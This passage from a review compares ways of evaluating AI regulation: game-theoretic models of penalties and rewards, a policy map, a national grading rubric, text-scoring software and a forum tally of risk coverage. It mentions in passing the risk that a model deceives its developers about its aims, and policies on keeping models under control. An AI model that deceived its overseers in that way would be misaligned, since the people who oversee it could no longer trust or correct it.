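| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | can make both better off |
| above 78% | safe | safe | adds little |

Han and colleagues found that penalties can slow unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation where the risk is low, which they call over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding safe developers sped up development and kept it safe, without over-regulation.

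The warning about over-regulation needs care when applied to catastrophes, because in the model a disaster wipes out the developer's own gains but hurts no one else. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can look acceptable. If outsiders could die, society would want precautions at a far lower risk, and many penalties that look excessive in the model would be justified. The model also leaves out some problems with rewards. Someone has to pay for them, the government has to identify which developers are safe, and, as with other subsidies, the money may go to precautions that developers would have taken anyway.

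*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the model by letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and penalising only those that broke one. This combination gave good results in the short races studied, whether the risk was high or low. California's SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own promises, but those promises are compulsory and can be vague, whereas a commitment in the model is optional and clearly means working safely.

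These results come from equations and simulations. They show which facts would matter if developers behaved as the models assume, so in practice they are mainly useful for identifying the assumptions behind confident claims about penalties or rewards.

### A map of harms, designs and targets

Rubrics need less information than the economic models, because an evaluator can apply them to the text of a law without knowing the probability of a disaster. The simplest one produces no scores. Justin Curl, a law student at Harvard, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, classify proposals by the harm they address (six kinds), the design of the intervention (seven factors) and the part of the AI industry it targets (seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users).

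Curl and Rozenshtein classify SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act under security threats. Both laws mainly target model developers. Colorado's AI Act deals with biased decisions, yet the media describe both it and SB 53 as landmark AI legislation. A legislator who copied one of these two laws would not get the benefits of the other.

Several of the design factors cover features of harm that Salamon's scales omit. Harms that happen quickly or cannot be reversed favour prevention, while slower ones leave time to learn from mistakes. Developers pay first for prevention and typically pass the cost on to customers. If the law responds only after harm, victims bear the cost first and may need a lawyer to recover it.

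Curl and Rozenshtein also argue that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, whereas the two are interchangeable in the expected-fine calculation for a single firm. If they are right, a government would often gain more by hiring investigators than by raising the maximum fine. But their main source is research on crime, and a company with a large legal department may weigh a small chance of punishment more dispassionately than an individual offender does.

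The map cannot resolve conflicts between its factors. Encouraging developers to publish model weights, for example, can reduce the concentration of power but make it harder to stop criminals from using the models. The categories also overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that using AI to charge customers different prices can cause privacy, economic and bias harms. The map therefore shares some of the ambiguity of Salamon's scheme, and it has no scores to compare with later results.

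### Grading a country's policies

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) provides a way to grade a country's whole set of national AI policies as of a chosen date. It uses 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. An evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1, for no relevant provision, to 5, for a fully specified one, and must cite the provision that supports the score. If the evidence is missing or unreadable, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

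One of the rubric's best features is that it separates how detailed a policy is from whether anyone has to follow it. In Prabhakar and colleagues' example, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 for legal force because they are binding laws. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get a 2 because it is official but voluntary guidance, though it could still score well on items about its content.

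The overall score is less useful, because its default weights produce odd results. Each category counts for 20%, however many criteria it contains. Enforceability, one of six criteria in its category, therefore counts for less of the total (3.3%) than public trust, one of five in another category (4%). A country that went from no enforcement to the highest mark would gain only 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results. Evaluators may choose other weights if they declare them first and also report the default result.

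The default scope is also a problem for anyone interested in frontier AI in the United States, because it excludes laws below the national level, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An evaluator can include them by declaring a wider scope.

Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to any country's complete set of policies. They recommend that several people score the same policies independently and measure their agreement before any discussion, but this has not been done yet either. They also warn that a high score would show only what a government has put on paper.

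### Scoring proposals with software

A person can read only so many bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), from July, describes software that estimates how strongly a text emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each goal has its own rubric, with 31 lines in all. The software works in four steps:

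1. It divides the text into overlapping passages of 200 words.
2. It converts each passage and each rubric line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It measures how close each passage is to each line.
4. For each line, it keeps the score of the closest passage.

Carvão and colleagues built the rubrics using 24 expert interviews and 91 selected policies, most of them American. For 73 of the 91 policies (80%), the software gave its highest score to the goal under which the researchers had classified the policy. This result is encouraging but partly circular, because the same policies helped shape the rubrics.

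The software had particular trouble with safety. The 20 policies filed under safety and security scored an average of 53.3 for that goal and 54.7 for national security. Carvão and colleagues see the overlap as a real feature of policy, since protecting a system from hackers serves both goals. That is plausible, but it also means the scores cannot reliably separate the two. The researchers also tried the software on 883 other American documents and found similar patterns, but they had no correct scores to check these results against.

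Grading with a commercial chatbot gives very different scores. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, the software gave competition 50 and industrial policy 39, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave them 100 and 2.5. Carvão and colleagues claim only that their scores follow the rubric more evenly, not that they are better. Having a panel of experts score the same law independently would help show which scores are more accurate.

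The software's most serious limitation is that it measures only whether a text discusses a subject, not what the text would do about it. A bill that requires outside audits and a bill that bars states from requiring them could get similar scores. The software can help a legislator's staff find the relevant passages in hundreds of bills, but someone still has to read those passages.

### Counting which risks are covered

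In a 2026 online forum post, one person scored 21 instruments, including laws, declarations and company policies, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including measures against it, and 3 for backing those measures with enforcement. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64 out of 3.

The scoring method accounts for part of the enormous gaps that figure suggests. A law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would average only 0.10, even if legislators wrote it only for that risk. The average also weights every risk equally, so the rubric, like Salamon's scales, doesn't account for how likely or how large a harm is. The scores for individual risks are more informative. Eleven of the 29 risks had almost no coverage in any instrument, including the risk that a model deceives its developers about its aims.

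The analysis rated Anthropic's voluntary safety policy at 2.3 for keeping models under control and the EU's AI Act at 1.3. A single scale that mixes detail with enforcement can rank a specific promise above a binding but general duty. The scores are also inconsistent, because an average above 2 requires at least one 3, yet the author reports that no company policy got a 3 on any risk. The author published the supporting excerpts and reasoning, so others can look for the error.

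### Checking scores against results

| Method | What it grades | Who grades | Evidence of reliability | Checked against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of AI policy | nothing; it sorts proposals | the reader | none | no |
| National framework | a country's AI policies | human evaluators | agreement test proposed | no |
| Scoring software | a text's emphasis on five goals | software, using the researchers' weights | 73 of 91 texts matched their category | no |
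| Forum analysis | coverage of 29 risks | one person | excerpts published, no second scorer | no |

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare scores with enforcement actions, compliance records and incidents. This will be difficult with few countries. With the eight in their comparison, the correlation between scores and results would have to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual statistical test. Even a correlation that strong might arise because richer countries have both better-written laws and safer companies.

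Incident counts could also mislead, because a country that requires companies to report incidents will record more of them than a country that does not. A good law could therefore appear to make AI more dangerous. Researchers would need a measure that does not depend on reporting requirements, such as the results of identical security tests at companies under different rules.
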